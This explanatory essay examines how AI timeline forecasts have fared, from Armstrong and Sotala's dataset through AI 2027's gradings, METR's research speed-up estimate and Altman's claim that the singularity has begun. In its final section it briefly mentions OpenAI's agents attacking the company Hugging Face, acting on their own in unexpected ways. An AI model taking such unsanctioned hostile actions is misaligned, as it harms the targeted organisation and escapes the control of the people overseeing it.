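Eight of these dates have passed. Seven of the forecasts missed, and the only one that came true was about hardware. Until an event happens, every expired date for it is a miss, so the record so far doesn't show whether a forecaster was ten years early or predicted something impossible. The table also contains only forecasts that became well known, so a fairer test needs a larger collection.

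### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala counted 95 of them as dates for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged.

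Of the 95 dates, 34 lay between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern. A popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make the work seem relevant, but too far off to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

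Part of the cluster may come from how Armstrong extracted the dates. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, for example, becomes 2017, which is 24 years after he wrote. If "within forty years" is read as a range, its midpoint is 20 years away, which puts the prediction in the cluster. Armstrong acknowledged that he had to make judgement calls about such phrases.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later version of the data, removes duplicates and surveys that had been counted as single predictions, leaving 65 entries. It records the year from which each person's statement implied that AI would more likely than not exist. The median is 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method.

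In this version, the correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted time remaining until AI is only 0.13. If forecasters had been closing in on a fixed date, the time remaining should have fallen by about a year every year. But this is a weak test, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other. The six from before 1980 seem to have been unusually optimistic. They may not have been typical of their time, since most computer scientists in a 1970s survey did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

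Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable dates, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet marked predictions based on "expert authority", meaning that the forecaster gave no reason beyond an expert's intuition, but did not mark which forecasters were experts. The "expert authority" label applied to 62 entries, exactly the number of experts in the paper. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks therefore appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

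Armstrong then repeated the count with AI Impacts' four occupational groups. The AGI researchers in the table worked specifically on machines with general intelligence.

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years away | Dates more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ considerably, although some are very small. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away holds in every group except "others". We can't use the difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers to judge which group knows more, since people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it.

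### Do forecasters expect to live to see it?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. In Armstrong and Sotala's version, AI experts predict that AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death.

To test this, they subtracted each forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted year of AI. A result of zero would fit the law perfectly. Only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) came within five years of zero. Armstrong's first write-up, *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, had found 6 out of 37. For these earlier figures, Sotala assumed everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if already older.

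Under a looser version of the law, the predicted date only has to fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Sotala took the earliest prediction from each of 46 people and found that 19 expected AI before their death and 27 after it. AI Impacts tested whether older forecasters gave nearer dates, as they would if people aimed for the end of their lives. The correlation between age and time to AI was −0.017, which is practically zero.

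Grace's correction doesn't affect these results, because they don't use the expert column. The forecasters in this history don't follow the law consistently either. Kurzweil would be 81 in 2029, which fits the law well, but 97 in 2045. Solomonoff was about 59 when he calculated an infinity point that would have come when he was about 110.

### Four ways to get a date wrong

Von Foerster's curve failed because population growth depended on a link between prosperity and births that later disappeared. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently in some respect the model ignores, and asking whether the model would still hold. This test could have exposed the curve's weakness. If large numbers of parents had started having fewer children a century earlier, the hyperbola would have ended before 1960, and nothing in the equation rules that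 out. Moore's law seemed fairly robust to them by the same test, since it mainly needed a market economy and no major catastrophe.

However, a robust hardware trend predicts only when the hardware will arrive. The computing power that Yudkowsky's 1996 essay expected for 2021 arrived, but the artificial researchers did not. Armstrong and Sotala call steady, well-funded work "grind" and new ideas "insight". People can often predict how long grind will take quite well, as they do with the release dates of video games, but anyone who bases a forecast on grind has to show that no new insight is needed.

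Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed in November 2026 to have proved it using Claude. If the proof holds up, enough computing and steady work may sometimes produce insights too, which would make hardware a better basis for predictions than it used to be. Even so, nobody in 2012 could have used hardware trends to predict that the proof would come in 2026.

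A vague target causes a different problem, because the date passes and people can't agree on whether the prediction came true. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, but adds that the uneven abilities of current systems make it difficult to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin expected AGI by the end of 2025 and defined it as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The same review marks that prediction as simply false. Taelin's definition can be checked because it is much narrower than most people's idea of general intelligence.

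The Singularity Institute's guess of 2005 to 2020 shows how incentives can influence a forecast. The institute said the date depended on funding, which it was asking for, and a nearer date made a donation look more useful. Its staff may have been sincere, but donors had good reason to discount the date.

Broader evidence also suggests that people who volunteer a forecast tend to give early dates. AI Impacts compared the public statements in its dataset with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys produced later dates and the rest roughly agreed, with an overall difference of about a decade. Selection could explain this without any dishonesty, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it.

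People who warn about AI also have incentives. A near date makes a threat sound more urgent, although forecasters lose credibility if it proves wrong. The AI Futures Project now campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, so its early dates support its cause. But in 2025 it moved its dates later by several years, even though this weakened its case.

### Forecasts that were too slow

A list of expired dates will mostly show people expecting AI too early, even if just as many expect it too late, because predictions that are too early are proved wrong sooner. If someone predicts AI for 2020, the error is plain in 2021, but a prediction of 2060 can't be shown to be too late until AI exists.

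Large revisions suggest that some predicted dates may have been too late rather than too early. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, describes a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The size of the shift suggests that AI had progressed faster than many researchers expected, though the new date may also be wrong.

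In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The median for its superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions, was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition, which requires AI to be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

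Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AI much sooner than the experts did. In late July 2026, their median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second date is 18 years before the experts' 2050, partly because the definitions differ, so the gap doesn't measure how far the two groups disagree.

Some forecasts for 2025 underestimated AI progress and others overestimated it. Forecasters in one survey expected AI companies to earn about half of what they did. But they expected the best model to score 88% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and it scored 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also describes forecasters overshooting, and advises them as a group not to change their views much because of it. So panels don't consistently underestimate AI. They may overestimate a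 score on a particular test and still underestimate how useful the models will become.

Even forecasters known for early dates have set some dates too late. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, wrote a blog post describing the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of his co-authors, praises how much he got right and notes that he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but AI did so in 2022.

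### AI 2027 and its first gradings

AI 2027 is the best-known dated forecast based on the software loop. In its scenario, a fictional leading company builds AI that can do all of its coding by about March 2027. That AI speeds up research, leading to an intelligence explosion starting around mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, though that doesn't commit them to a year.

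In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained that the timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The year in the title was not a consensus among the authors. A median leaves an even chance that the event comes later, so even Kokotajlo would not have been surprised by a miss of a year or two.

In early 2026, AI Futures Project began grading its AI 2027 scenario by comparing actual progress on each quantity with the progress it had described. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern compute, so the group preferred to average by category. At 65%, the scenario's intelligence explosion would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected it about a year later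 than that, because it thought compute and research staff would grow more slowly.

The scenario's descriptions were more accurate than its numbers. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) agrees with the scenario that AI agents became very useful for coding and research in 2025 while consumer versions struggled. But the scenario was wrong about competition. It put one company three to nine months ahead of the others, and the real lead was two months at most.

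Their own forecasts moved both earlier and later. The table shows Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Published | Automated coder | Pace compared with AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About March 2027, the scenario's date | |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Late 2029 | About 65% |
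| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Not graded |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | 70 to 90% |
| November 2026 | No new date, but a harder milestone in 2027 | AI's contribution 5 months ahead |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed part of the change.

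For the August forecast, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, included a simple calculation. They took the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, subtracted one, and assumed that the remainder grows exponentially:

1. Kokotajlo estimated the speed-up at 2, so the remainder was 1.
2. He thought that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, or a remainder of 19.
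3. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

The result depends on a starting value that is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff had reported a 4x speed-up, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. METR's study of developers had found 1.2x at most, though METR thought this was too low. Starting from 1.2x would delay the date to about May 2029. Kokotajlo's overall median was earlier than the date from the simple calculation because he also considered other evidence.

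### After METR's report

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, changed these forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given this an even chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

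One can also compare the scenario's own markers for the end of 2026 with the latest figures.

| Marker | AI 2027 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software research from AI | 1.9 times | About 2.4 times at Anthropic |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $55 billion | Near $70 billion at OpenAI |
| Leading company's value | $2.5 trillion | About $1.4 trillion for OpenAI |
| Coding task completed 80% of the time | About 3 working weeks | About 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview |

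The first figure assumes that METR is right and that software had supplied half of all progress. Software must then improve 2.4 times as fast to make total progress 1.7 times as fast. The revenue figure comes from a September Axios report that relied on unnamed sources, and the valuation is what Bloomberg said OpenAI was seeking that month. Mythos Preview dates from the spring, and newer models may do much better. But the scenario was far ahead of reality on this measure when METR tested that model, because three working weeks is about 40 times as long as three hours. Whether AI 2027 is ahead of or behind reality overall depends on which markers one trusts.

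METR's estimate was also unlikely according to the AI Futures Project's own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The model may have been wrong, but the mismatch is also a reason to suspect that METR's measurement is too high. At 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's 80% share would amount to a speed-up of only 1.24, which would require a much smaller revision.

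Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gave a date of July or September 2027. Extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 had a median of February 2027, but runs that also matched slower progress in May gave later dates. Nearly all the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of those data, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

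Other readers drew weaker conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the default. Naam cites data from Google, as well as OpenAI, as evidence that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than AI 2027 implied. Mother Jones reports that later in November, OpenAI published richer data than METR had been able to. On a measure similar to METR's, the company found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. So one leading company may be ahead of the scenario while another is not.

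Some of the new warnings have deadlines that will pass soon. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who worry about AI. If neither happens by May 2027, that would be only weak evidence against his warning, because he gave no probability in that statement.

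The new forecast for 2027 also assumes that companies don't deliberately slow down, although its authors are urging them to. If companies do slow down, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and this wouldn't show whether the forecast was right or wrong. Checking it would require an estimate of what would have happened without the slowdown.

### Altman's claim that the singularity is here

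In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the podcast *Relentless* that we are now, in a sense, in the singularity. According to Vesti.bg, he added that he and his colleagues had discussed this moment over lunch a decade earlier without taking it very seriously. He used the word in its broadest sense, to mean a period of compounding progress, as he had in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity".

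Whether this claim holds depends on which of the three meanings Yudkowsky separated in 2007 one uses. If a singularity is just accelerating change, Altman has a reasonable case, though one could have made a similar case in many earlier decades. Vinge's version requires an intelligence greater than ours, and current systems still fall short of people in important ways. An intelligence explosion requires improvements in AI to keep making the next ones come faster, and METR's data could not settle whether that is happening.

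Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote a study of famous AI predictions with Armstrong and colleagues, thought the singularity had not yet happened. Marcus had rejected the claim that it had, too, using Kurzweil's definition. For *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) interviewed two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed about the result.

Under Vesti.bg's fairly strict test, AI must do most of the research while the human contribution keeps shrinking, its gains must carry over to other fields, and each generation must help build a much stronger successor in less time than the last. No existing benchmark measures all of this. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face made Altman's remark seem more plausible. It showed that the agents could act on their own in unexpected ways, but not that they could improve themselves without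 people.

The report also points out that Altman sells the systems he is judging, and that investors and customers may value OpenAI more highly if they believe him. That doesn't make him wrong, but without agreed criteria, he could have made the same announcement a year earlier or later and nobody could have refuted it. His 2025 prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030, the year Vinge's window ends, is easier to check.
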